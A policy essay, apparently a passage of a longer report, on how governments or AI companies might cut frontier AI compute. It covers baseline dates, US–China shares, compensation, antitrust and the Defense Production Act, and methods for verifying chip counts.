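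The choice of date also affects the balance between companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic at 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, or 54% of OpenAI's fleet. A year later, Anthropic's fleet was 68% the size of OpenAI's. An equal percentage cut would lock in the ratio on the chosen date, so Anthropic would want the later one.

A baseline date in the future is worse because developers can add chips before it arrives. Under a 50% cut, every two chips a company adds before the date let it keep one more afterwards. Even without a deliberate rush, ordinary growth could offset much of the cut. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a fleet would grow by 73% in the six months after the parties announced a deal, and halving it then would leave it at 87% of its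 size at the announcement. A developer growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI did, would double in six months, so the cut would only return it to its original size.

The obvious way to keep companies from building up compute to raise their baselines is to set the baseline at a date before the talks began. However, this penalizes companies that have since expanded for ordinary commercial reasons, and verifiers have to reconstruct how much compute each company had from invoices and power bills. Negotiators could reduce the penalty by averaging several past quarters, but this would give anyone growing quickly a lower baseline.

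Chips on order raise a similar problem. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and a count at the start of the year would have missed much of that hardware. Deliveries are now so large that moving the count by a few weeks could change the result. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter and more than all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's fleet includes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters from sale to operation, so a count of running chips would miss many that buyers had already paid for. If the baseline includes orders, companies will place more. One compromise would be to count only orders signed before the talks.

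OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, so it matters whether a cut applies to the chips' owners or their users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and Google rents some of them to Anthropic. If the cut applied to owners, Google could meet its obligation by ending that contract, which would reduce a rival's compute but not its own lab's. A cut aimed at developers has to count the chips each one uses, whoever owns them.

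It can also be unclear which company is using a chip. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models from Anthropic or OpenAI on their own platforms, and the developer may not be able to move the chips that run those models to research. Anthropic pays for this compute, while OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent at Microsoft. According to Epoch AI, whether this compute is counted could change the estimates for the two companies by around 10% to 25%. A company would want to count these chips in its baseline but not in its later totals, so the definition has to stay the same before and after the cut. It seems sensible to count each chip once, for the party that decides what it is used for.

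Easier substitutes for a chip count are also unreliable. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity at year's end, about 74% of OpenAI's 1.9. Faster growth late in the year and cheaper chips may explain the difference, but a baseline in dollars would still differ greatly from one in watts.

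The oil cartel OPEC and its partners have long had such disputes. Their agreement of April 2020 measured cuts from each country's October 2018 production, except that Saudi Arabia and Russia each received a baseline of 11 million barrels a day. In July 2021 the United Arab Emirates, which had since expanded its capacity, refused to extend the deal until the others agreed to raise its baseline from about 3.17 million to 3.5 million barrels a day, starting in May 2022. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that OPEC's members had exceeded their quotas 96% of the time since the quotas began in 1982. Compute negotiators should expect similar fights over exceptions, and agreeing on a baseline will not by itself stop participants from exceeding their limits.

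### The United States and China

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If an agreement halved the two countries' combined compute, from 82% of that supply to 41%, cutting both by the same percentage would leave the United States with 36% and China with 5%. Capping both at the same level would leave the United States with 31% and China with 10%, so the United States would lose 57% of its compute and China would lose none. Exempting China would give the same result.

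The United States would prefer the equal percentage cut, which preserves its advantage of about seven to one. China would prefer the ceiling, or any formula that lets it keep growing while the United States cuts. Scher and colleagues accept that their uniform training limits would give up the US technological lead, but they think avoiding a race to superintelligence is worth it.

The US lead in chips may matter less than its size suggests. Despite the sixteenfold US advantage in compute, the Institute for Progress puts the best Chinese models only about 6.5 months behind, according to a Russian news report, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute attributes part of China's success to distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A US negotiator who insisted on preserving the chip ratio could therefore use up a lot of goodwill to protect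 a lead of several months, unless the agreement also addressed distillation.

The two governments would also disagree about the baseline date, because a later one favours the United States. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, citing Epoch AI data, the United States received 60% to 63% of new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The unit also matters if the parties negotiate a ratio, because China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power.

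China's total is itself in dispute:

- Epoch AI's ownership estimate gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.
- Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, roughly a third of China's compute. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.
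- The Institute for Progress estimates that China now has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and about a million rented through foreign clouds. It expects 8.8 million in 2027.
- A Chinese official figure, relayed by 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), is 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. An exaflop here is $10^{18}$ operations a second.

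The official figure is given without a number format, which makes it ambiguous by a factor of two. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations a second in an 8-bit format and half that in a 16-bit one, so the total could mean 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it is 8-bit or 2.6 million if it is 16-bit. The lowest reading of China's baseline differs from the Institute for Progress estimate by a factor of 3.5. China would gain from a high official baseline if all parties cut by the same percentage, but from a low one if small parties were exempt.

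A country with smuggled chips has an incentive not to declare them. Suppose China had 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a third of them smuggled, and agreed to give up half. If it declared everything, it would keep 1 million. If it declared only the legal chips, it would keep half of those plus all of the smuggled ones, or about 1.33 million, so its real cut would be only a third. Declaring the smuggled chips would also mean admitting how its companies got around US export controls, so a workable deal might need an amnesty for chips that a party declares by a fixed date.

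Compute rented abroad raises a different problem, because it could plausibly count toward the totals of as many as three countries. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud firm, the chips are American by ownership, Malaysian by location, and Chinese by use. The Institute for Progress expects China's foreign cloud access to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. A rule based only on location would leave that compute out of China's total, and Chinese developers could make up for a domestic cut by renting more abroad.

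A national cut might not reduce frontier labs' compute. The five largest US cloud and technology companies own over 70% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, or about 14 million. The five developers in the table above used about 6.1 million. If the United States halved the 14 million, it could in principle leave those developers' compute intact and take the whole cut from advertising systems, other businesses and foreign customers. A treaty between states therefore has to limit frontier development directly or require each government to impose a minimum share of the cut on its leading developers.

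Negotiators could give up on formulas and bargain over a ratio, as the naval powers did in 1922. Article IV of the Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had asked for 70% of the American figure and settled for 60%, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to add to their fortifications on many Pacific islands. But the lower rank caused resentment in Japan. In December 1934 the Japanese government gave notice that it would end the treaty, which lapsed two years later. A ratio can hold for a while if the weaker party gets something else in exchange, but a rising power may not accept it for long.

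The American–Japanese ratio of five to three roughly matched the existing fleets, by the American count. The same ratio today would give the United States 25.6 points out of 41 and China 15.4. China could expand its compute by more than half, while the United States would give up 64% of its own. It is hard to imagine an American president signing that. Washington would probably only accept a ratio much closer to seven to one, and Beijing would want a lot in return.

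How much a country would want in return for accepting cuts depends on who expects to fall behind. The AI Futures Project's Plan A leaves its hardest disputes to negotiation, and expects countries to ban practices that most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider unsafe. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement should leave less room for such bargaining, and that any voting rule acceptable to either the United States or China would tend to be unacceptable to the other. It also doubts that China thinks it is losing, given its strength in batteries, power plants and industrial robots. A reply on behalf of the plan concedes that such confidence would weaken China's motive to sign, but adds that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China were catching up.

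That reply seems right, and it makes a formula harder to agree on. China is most likely to accept an equal percentage cut when it fears being left behind, but that is also when the United States is least willing to cut. A fixed formula would still help with the critique's main objection, because it would set allowances before the next dispute.

The United States could also cut compute on its own. The AI Futures Project estimates that if US companies halted, Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up, so it considers a temporary domestic slowdown acceptable. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again.

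### Countries with little compute

An equal percentage cut is hardest on countries that plan to grow. Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* puts Europe's share of global AI compute at 5%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, based on known and announced projects, estimates that European AI data centers will grow from around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. If Europe had to halve its 2026 baseline and stay there, it would have around 1 gigawatt in 2031, less than 5% of the forecast capacity. A country that starts with no chips would give up nothing, but it could never acquire any.

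An exemption for small countries would fix this, but it would give companies a reason to move there. If forty countries could each hold 100,000 H100-equivalents without restriction, together they could hold 4 million, nearly as many as the Institute for Progress estimates for China. Most of those chips might belong to the same few American or Chinese companies. The exemption would have to cover a country's own developers and public institutions, and chips controlled by a foreign developer would have to count toward that developer's total.

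Scher and colleagues would instead offer smaller states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions as a fallback. A hospital in Kenya needs models that run reliably, but it doesn't necessarily need chips in Nairobi. For a government that worries about depending on Washington or Beijing, though, access that the two powers can withdraw is a poor substitute for owning the machines. The offer would be more persuasive if it guaranteed a stated amount of compute under rules that neither power could change alone.

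### The case for and against equal percentages

The best argument for equal percentage cuts is that, like share caps, they are hard to aim at a single company. They are also simple enough for a legislature to write into law, and companies gain nothing by splitting or merging.

This protection depends on the baseline. An official who wanted to hurt Anthropic could choose the end of 2024, when its fleet was 54% of OpenAI's, and defend the choice as a neutral way to prevent a build-up. Choosing whether to count rented or owned chips would do even more damage. To keep the advantage of simplicity, the government would have to fix the date and definitions for everyone at once, preferably before anyone has calculated who would benefit.

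Smaller developers object that equal treatment favours the leaders. In Public Radio East's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models argues that whoever has the strongest model will dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, makes a similar complaint about a privately coordinated slowdown, and Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warns that shut-out rivals would have to sell or close.

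This concern is about a freeze or a general slowdown, but it also applies to a proportional cut. If everyone progresses at a third of the old speed, a gap that used to take six months to close takes eighteen, and the leader can sell the better model throughout. Followers could still catch up faster by copying, and a small company might find it easier to hire researchers whose old employers no longer had enough chips for them. Neither seems likely to make up for the extra year.

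An equal percentage cut can also penalize caution. Suppose two developers each had 50 units of compute a year ago, and one has since doubled its fleet while the other held back over safety concerns. Cutting both by half would leave them with 50 and 25 units. One of Fist and colleagues' criteria for any intervention is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious labs and countries. An equal percentage cut from a recent baseline does not meet this criterion. A uniform share cap does better on research habits, but it also rewards the developer that built the bigger fleet.

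A common ceiling spares followers, but felipecalerof notes that company-level caps that bind only the leaders let followers catch up with them, which makes some types of risk worse. In the table of real fleets, a ceiling would turn one or two front-runners into five equals. A government would have more companies near the frontier to watch, and each would have a smaller lead and so less time to be careful. Someone who mainly fears the concentration of power might still prefer five equal companies.

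The EU's carbon market was unfair in much the same way. For 2005 to 2007, the EU's emissions trading directive required governments to give away at least 95% of permits, and they mostly allocated them according to past emissions. A factory that had cleaned up early therefore got fewer permits than a dirtier competitor. From 2013, the EU tied most remaining free permits for industry to a benchmark, the average performance of the most efficient 10% of installations making the same product, and set aside 5% of all permits for new entrants.

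Only part of this applies to compute. felipecalerof doubts that tradable permits would work as well for chips as for carbon, because a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it, while an operation used for frontier research is not equivalent to one used in a start-up. A benchmark is also hard to define when nobody agrees on what a developer should produce with its compute. A set-aside for newcomers is much easier to copy. In the example with 80 units, holding back 5% would take 4 units from the three existing developers. If they gave these up in proportion to their shares, the largest would keep 47.5 units instead of 50, and a new company could start with almost as much as the smallest has left.

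## Who pays, and what the law allows

A cap on capabilities R&D affects developers first, but they pass part of the cost on through their contracts and prices. At least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and internal use, so capping R&D at 20% of compute would have left it with about $4.1 billion of compute to use for something else in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI still devotes half of its compute to R&D, a 15% cap would free about $17.5 billion of its $50 billion compute budget for the year. Both figures are probably too high, because they count safety research as capabilities R&D.

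### Idle chips and chips that earn money

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and its capabilities work drops from 66,000 chips to 20,000. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent (a round number for illustration), the 46,000 freed chips cost about $800 million a year. Switching them off saves little of that, because it saves only the electricity. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw roughly 1.5 kilowatts, which costs 12 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A developer that rents chips at a fixed price may not save even the electricity cost.

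A developer therefore benefits from running a freed chip for customers at almost any price that covers the electricity. Research brings in no money until it leads to a better product, so moving chips to inference could raise a developer's profits in the first year. The loss comes later, when the developer has a weaker model to sell than it would have had.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post that proposes a US–China limit on new data centers, argues that every AI company would gain financially if they all slowed down together. It says businesses will need years to make full use of current models, so the returns to racing are shrinking while spending keeps compounding. No lab can stop alone without losing its position, but an enforced agreement would let revenue catch up. The post gives no figures. But if businesses are that slow to adopt AI, they will also be slow to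 buy the inference that the freed chips could supply.

### Whether customers would buy the extra inference

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 21% to 51%, so the supply of inference grows 2.4-fold. The effect on prices depends on the elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls 1%. If $\varepsilon$ is constant and developers sell everything they can produce, multiplying supply by $m$ multiplies the price by $m^{-1/\varepsilon}$ and revenue by $m^{1-1/\varepsilon}$.

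| Elasticity of demand | Change in price | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −83% | −59% |
| 1 | −59% | none |
| 2 | −36% | +56% |
| 3 | −26% | +81% |

If the price elasticity of demand is below 1, developers as a group would earn more by leaving the freed chips idle. A cap on capabilities R&D lets each developer do that on its own, but an agreement among developers to hold chips back would be an ordinary cartel.

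Past experience suggests that demand is elastic over several years. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Total spending on AI still rose. But rapid improvement in models also attracted customers, and a cap would slow that improvement. Demand is probably less elastic over a few months, because businesses need time to change how they work. Phasing in a cap over a year or two would give them that time and reduce the loss.

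The AI Futures Project's minimum of 70% for external inference is riskier for developers than a cap. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, and customers will use at most 21 of them, even at a much lower price. If the minimum applies to chips in use, the developer can run only 30 units in total. A quarter of those 30 must go to safety research, so weak demand would leave 70 units idle and only 1.5 for capabilities R&D, which is close to a halt.

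### Cloud companies, lenders and chipmakers

Developers often rent their chips under long contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years. Microsoft announced a month later that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. In November, Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion deal with OpenAI.

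If a contract requires payment whether or not the developer uses the chips, a cap costs the cloud company nothing as long as the developer can pay. But OpenAI signed these contracts expecting rapid growth. If investors stopped funding it, the cloud companies would have to find other customers while the price of inference was falling. Microsoft and Amazon could absorb that loss. A smaller cloud company that had borrowed against one developer's contract might default, and its lenders would bear the loss.

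The design of the cut could determine who pays under these contracts. Many commercial contracts excuse a party when a government order makes performance impossible. A developer might use such a clause if the government ordered it to switch off its chips. It would have a much weaker case under a share cap, which lets it keep renting the chips and use them for something else. It would have no case if it had volunteered for the cut.

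Some lenders have protected themselves in other ways. In October 2025, Meta financed its $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta's initial lease lasts only four years, but it guaranteed part of the site's value in case it leaves. Meta would therefore bear much of the loss from an empty building.

Chipmakers lose future sales, and the size of the loss depends on what the government limits. A share cap might cost them little, because a developer has to buy several chips for each one it adds to research. A cut in total chips would hurt them more, since developers' surplus chips would compete with new ones. A supply quota would reduce the number of chips sold but raise the price of each. It would also give a windfall to companies that already own chips, mainly the large cloud companies.

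Shareholders would react before most of these losses occurred. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* predicts that a slowdown would trigger a stock market correction, but argues that a managed correction now would be less harmful than one after AI companies have borrowed more.

### Customers and researchers

Customers would get cheaper access to current models and wait longer for better ones. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters would probably gain, but a patient would lose if the wait for better models delayed the discovery of a drug they need.

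Academic researchers would also benefit from cheaper inference, and perhaps from cheaper rented chips. A supply quota would hurt them, because universities would have to bid against companies for scarce hardware.

For safety researchers, the rule's effect depends mainly on whether it reserves any compute for them. A 5% safety minimum applied to OpenAI's 2026 budget would be worth about $2.5 billion a year, more than a quarter of the roughly $9 billion that Congress gives the National Science Foundation. However, the AI Futures Project warns that strict publication rules could make the research less useful, because a company might keep its production code out of experiments it must publish.

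### Compensation, buyouts and tax relief

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes property, but usually not when it only restricts how owners use it. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could move to war work. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had never taken possession of the mines. A cap on research chips looks similar to that order, though courts can still require payment if a restriction is severe enough. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court ruled that the government had to pay for raisins it made growers set aside in a federal reserve. If a law made developers give chips to a compute reserve, the government would probably have to pay for those too.

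A government could also pay when the law does not require it. The main argument against this is that shareholders knew regulation was possible and would have kept the profits if it had never come. Compensation based on the number of chips would also give the most money to the companies that had expanded the fastest. But companies and lenders facing large losses will fight the cut in Congress and in court, and some developers may move abroad. Compensating them may allow the cut to take effect sooner.

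If the government paid developers for each hour a chip stood idle, they would switch off chips that could have served customers. Paying a fixed sum based on past use avoids this problem.

A buyout removes the chips, so the developer can't switch them back on if the agreement collapses. Halving the compute of the five US developers in Epoch AI's estimates would mean buying about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. At an illustrative $15,000 each, that would cost $46 billion, not counting buildings and power connections. Most of the money would go to the cloud companies that own the chips, while the developers that rent them would lose access. Announcing the cut would lower the market price, so sellers would want the earlier price. The government could pay extra for chips that owners had not declared, but only for those acquired before a fixed date. Otherwise people would buy chips just to sell them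 to the government.

Taxpayers would not have to fund a buyout. When the United States ended its tobacco quotas in 2004, it paid quota holders and growers about $10 billion over ten years and charged the cost to tobacco manufacturers and importers. A levy on inference could similarly shift the cost to AI companies and their customers, but it would make inference more expensive just when developers needed to sell more of it.

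Tax relief is easier to hide in a budget, but it may not help companies much. Since 2025, US law has let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in its first year. An owner that has already deducted the cost of its chips gains nothing from permission to write them off. A developer that rents chips and makes a loss has no profits to deduct from, so it would benefit only from a tax credit that the government paid in cash.

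### A new statute

A statute is the most secure basis for a cut because it can bind every developer, fund compensation and give auditors legal powers. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose some kinds of pacing alone, but that other kinds, and an agency with the power to compel audits, may need approval from Congress. Amodei also considers regulating all US frontier companies the most effective method because it covers those unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes his argument and objects that established companies can bear the burden of regulation much more easily than new ones.

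Congress is not close to passing a compute limit. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but it deals with risk transparency, audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill's sponsors were still rewriting it in late November so that stronger state laws would stay in force. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it. Tam's *United States* describes other bipartisan bills that would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous AI systems, but none of these bills has become law.

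### Agreements between companies

Companies could act sooner by agreeing on a cut among themselves, but antitrust law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including most deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harms and benefits to competition. A joint limit on compute could closely resemble a limit on output.

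A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is harmful.

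In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose that developers pause when a model fails a safety test, and suggest ways to lower the legal risk. Each developer could make its own commitment without discussing it with the others, and an independent auditor could pass on test results so that the companies never communicate directly. The paper also advises developers to avoid restrictions on price or output that let them profit, and not to retaliate against companies that refuse to take part. These precautions suit a pause better than a proportional cut. A company can promise on its own to stop if its model proves dangerous, but a promise to cut by half if a competitor does the same is an offer to that competitor.

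Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay, writing that the government would not have to join the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The two positions are compatible if the early work consists of audits and testing, but not if it includes a joint limit on compute.

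On 18 September, less than a week after the essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint relies heavily on the public support Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis gave Amodei's proposals on 12 September. The complaint also cites the July statement by AI company employees as evidence that the coordination began earlier.

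The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks would therefore seem lawful on their theory. Amodei attributed the delay to security and alignment work in a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Their case has other weaknesses. Public support for an idea is not necessarily an agreement to carry it out, and US law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation. The plaintiffs would also have to show what better models they would otherwise have received. An explicit compute cut with percentages and a start date would give future plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

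The court has so far dealt with procedure and has not settled whether the companies made an agreement or broke the law. In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, the judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

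AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, used the phrase "moat-digging" and suspects that regulation plus an exemption would protect the leading companies from competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, thinks existing law allows some safety cooperation and offered to meet with any lab that has a concern.

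Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also reject a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warns that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cites the engineers' case and doubts that the agencies have the authority or expertise to weigh safety against competition. A third would regulate the developers rather than rely on cooperation, arguing that they have shown they lack the incentive to protect the public.

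The Justice Department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and an article in Lawfare suggests that they could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed plan. A favorable letter would not stop subscribers from suing. The agencies' 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks is a possible model for guidance, but Mondaq notes that it does not necessarily settle questions about the pace of development.

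### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 already contains something close to Amodei's waiver. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under the agreement. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the purpose. In 2020 the government used this section to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic. To use it for a compute cut, the president would have to find a threat to national defence, which seems unlikely at present. Trump responded to the September proposals by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

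The Act's better-known powers are a worse fit. They let the president put defence orders ahead of other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president could use them to claim chips for government work or direct new ones away from frontier developers. An order to stop using existing chips for research would be harder to defend in court, because it would not supply anything to anyone. To control a product's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must also find that the product is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market.

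Courts have blocked presidents who went beyond what Congress authorised, most famously Harry Truman when he seized the steel mills in 1952. Most of the Act's powers, though not Section 708, expire unless Congress renews them.

The Act has a stronger precedent for collecting information. In an October 2023 executive order, Joe Biden used it to require developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar order could help establish baselines before Congress decides on a cut.

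### The Institute for Progress's tests

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress are unsure whether pacing is worth its cost, mainly because the government might regulate badly. A slowdown could also delay economic growth and cures for diseases. For now they want policies that the country would not regret if the danger turned out to be small, and they propose five tests. A policy should:

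- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs and countries;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

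A cut in total chips or a supply quota does badly on the second test because both make existing AI scarcer. A share cap does well on that test if developers use the freed chips to serve customers. But it does poorly on the first test because it covers all capabilities R&D, including work that poses no serious danger. It also has trouble with the third test because, if the risks prove small, the public will have waited longer for better models and received only cheaper inference in return.

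A cap that takes effect only after AI crosses a danger threshold does better on both counts, which is why the Institute for Progress prefers that approach. None of its 23 near-term recommendations is a compute cut, and some would increase US computing power by making data centers easier to build and power. It still wants the government to prepare for pacing, partly because it fears that a frightened public would otherwise demand a cruder measure, such as a ban on AI data centers.

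## Counting the chips

Governments can enforce a compute cut only on chips they know about. A verifier can find chips by following them from the factory to the data center and comparing the records that different parties keep along the way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten verification methods, finds none of them foolproof, and suggests combining them so that some cover the weaknesses of others.

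### From the factory to the data center

Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the silicon wafers that enter each factory and the chips that leave it. A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 chips the size of an H100, but some turn out faulty. If a factory processed 10,000 wafers and reported that 70% of the chips worked when 80% did, it could hide 60,000 chips. Inspectors could catch this by checking deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, which every such chip needs. The count would still miss chips made before the agreement and chips from factories whose government refuses entry. China's factories matter more than they used to because, according to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power.

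Sales records show who bought the chips, but they go out of date when the buyer resells the chips, and a shell company can conceal the real buyer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to send employees to watch a production run and follow every sealed crate to its destination, which was expensive and open to abuse. In January 2026 BIS, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, required an independent laboratory to test every shipment under certain export licences. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

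A registry of serial numbers extends each chip's record past its first sale. *OHGOOD*, a proposal on LessWrong, outlines an organisation that would record who owns each AI chip. Owners would report every purchase, sale and disposal. Disposals are a weak point because an owner could report a working chip as broken and move it elsewhere. If a country had a million chips and 5% failed each year, inspectors would have 50,000 broken chips to examine annually.

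A registry also misses chips sold before it opened, unless data centers declare them. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a set of notes on MIRI's draft treaty, suggests that governments require reports of all clusters above 16 H100s and check them against sales records and interviews with data center technicians. Malaysia is moving toward declarations for its own reasons. Its trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). However, a declaration can leave out a whole building.

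Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that international inspectors count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start immediately, since this needs no new technology. An owner who knows the date of a visit can move chips beforehand, so inspectors have to arrive at short notice. The New START nuclear treaty allowed the United States and Russia each up to 18 inspections a year.

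Satellite images and power data can reveal undeclared sites. Satellites can detect cooling equipment and waste heat, though Wasil and colleagues note that an owner can put a data center underground or disguise it as another heavy user of energy. Power use also gives a rough count of the chips inside. The chips Epoch AI tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 150 megawatts in all. If a verifier can use that power draw to estimate the number of chips to within 5%, the owner could remove 5,000 of them without causing a discrepancy.

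### Checking a random sample

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If a fraction $f$ of the registry's records is false and inspectors check $n$ records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

If a fraction $f$ of records is false, a single check fails to find a false record with probability $1-f$, and all $n$ checks fail with probability $(1-f)^n$. If 1% of records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding one. The size of the registry hardly matters, so 300 checks work as well for 20 million chips as for 100,000. If only 0.1% of records are false, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence.

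The formula assumes that owners can't predict which records inspectors will choose, that the choices are independent, and that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If they recognise only half, the chance of success with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. The choices are no longer independent if inspectors save on travel by checking whole sites. Suppose the false 1% is all at 10 of 1,000 equally large sites. A team that visits 30 sites and counts every chip in them has only a 26% chance of visiting at least one of the ten, however many chips it counts.

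Inspectors can find missing chips by picking entries from the registry and checking that the listed chips are there. To find unlisted chips, they also have to pick chips from the racks and look them up in the registry, which only works in buildings they know about. The parties also need to agree on how many errors count as a violation, because a registry of 20 million chips will contain some honest mistakes.

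### Converting different chips

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. US export rules use a similar measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at either its 8-bit or its 16-bit speed, so TPP avoids some of the ambiguity in China's official total.

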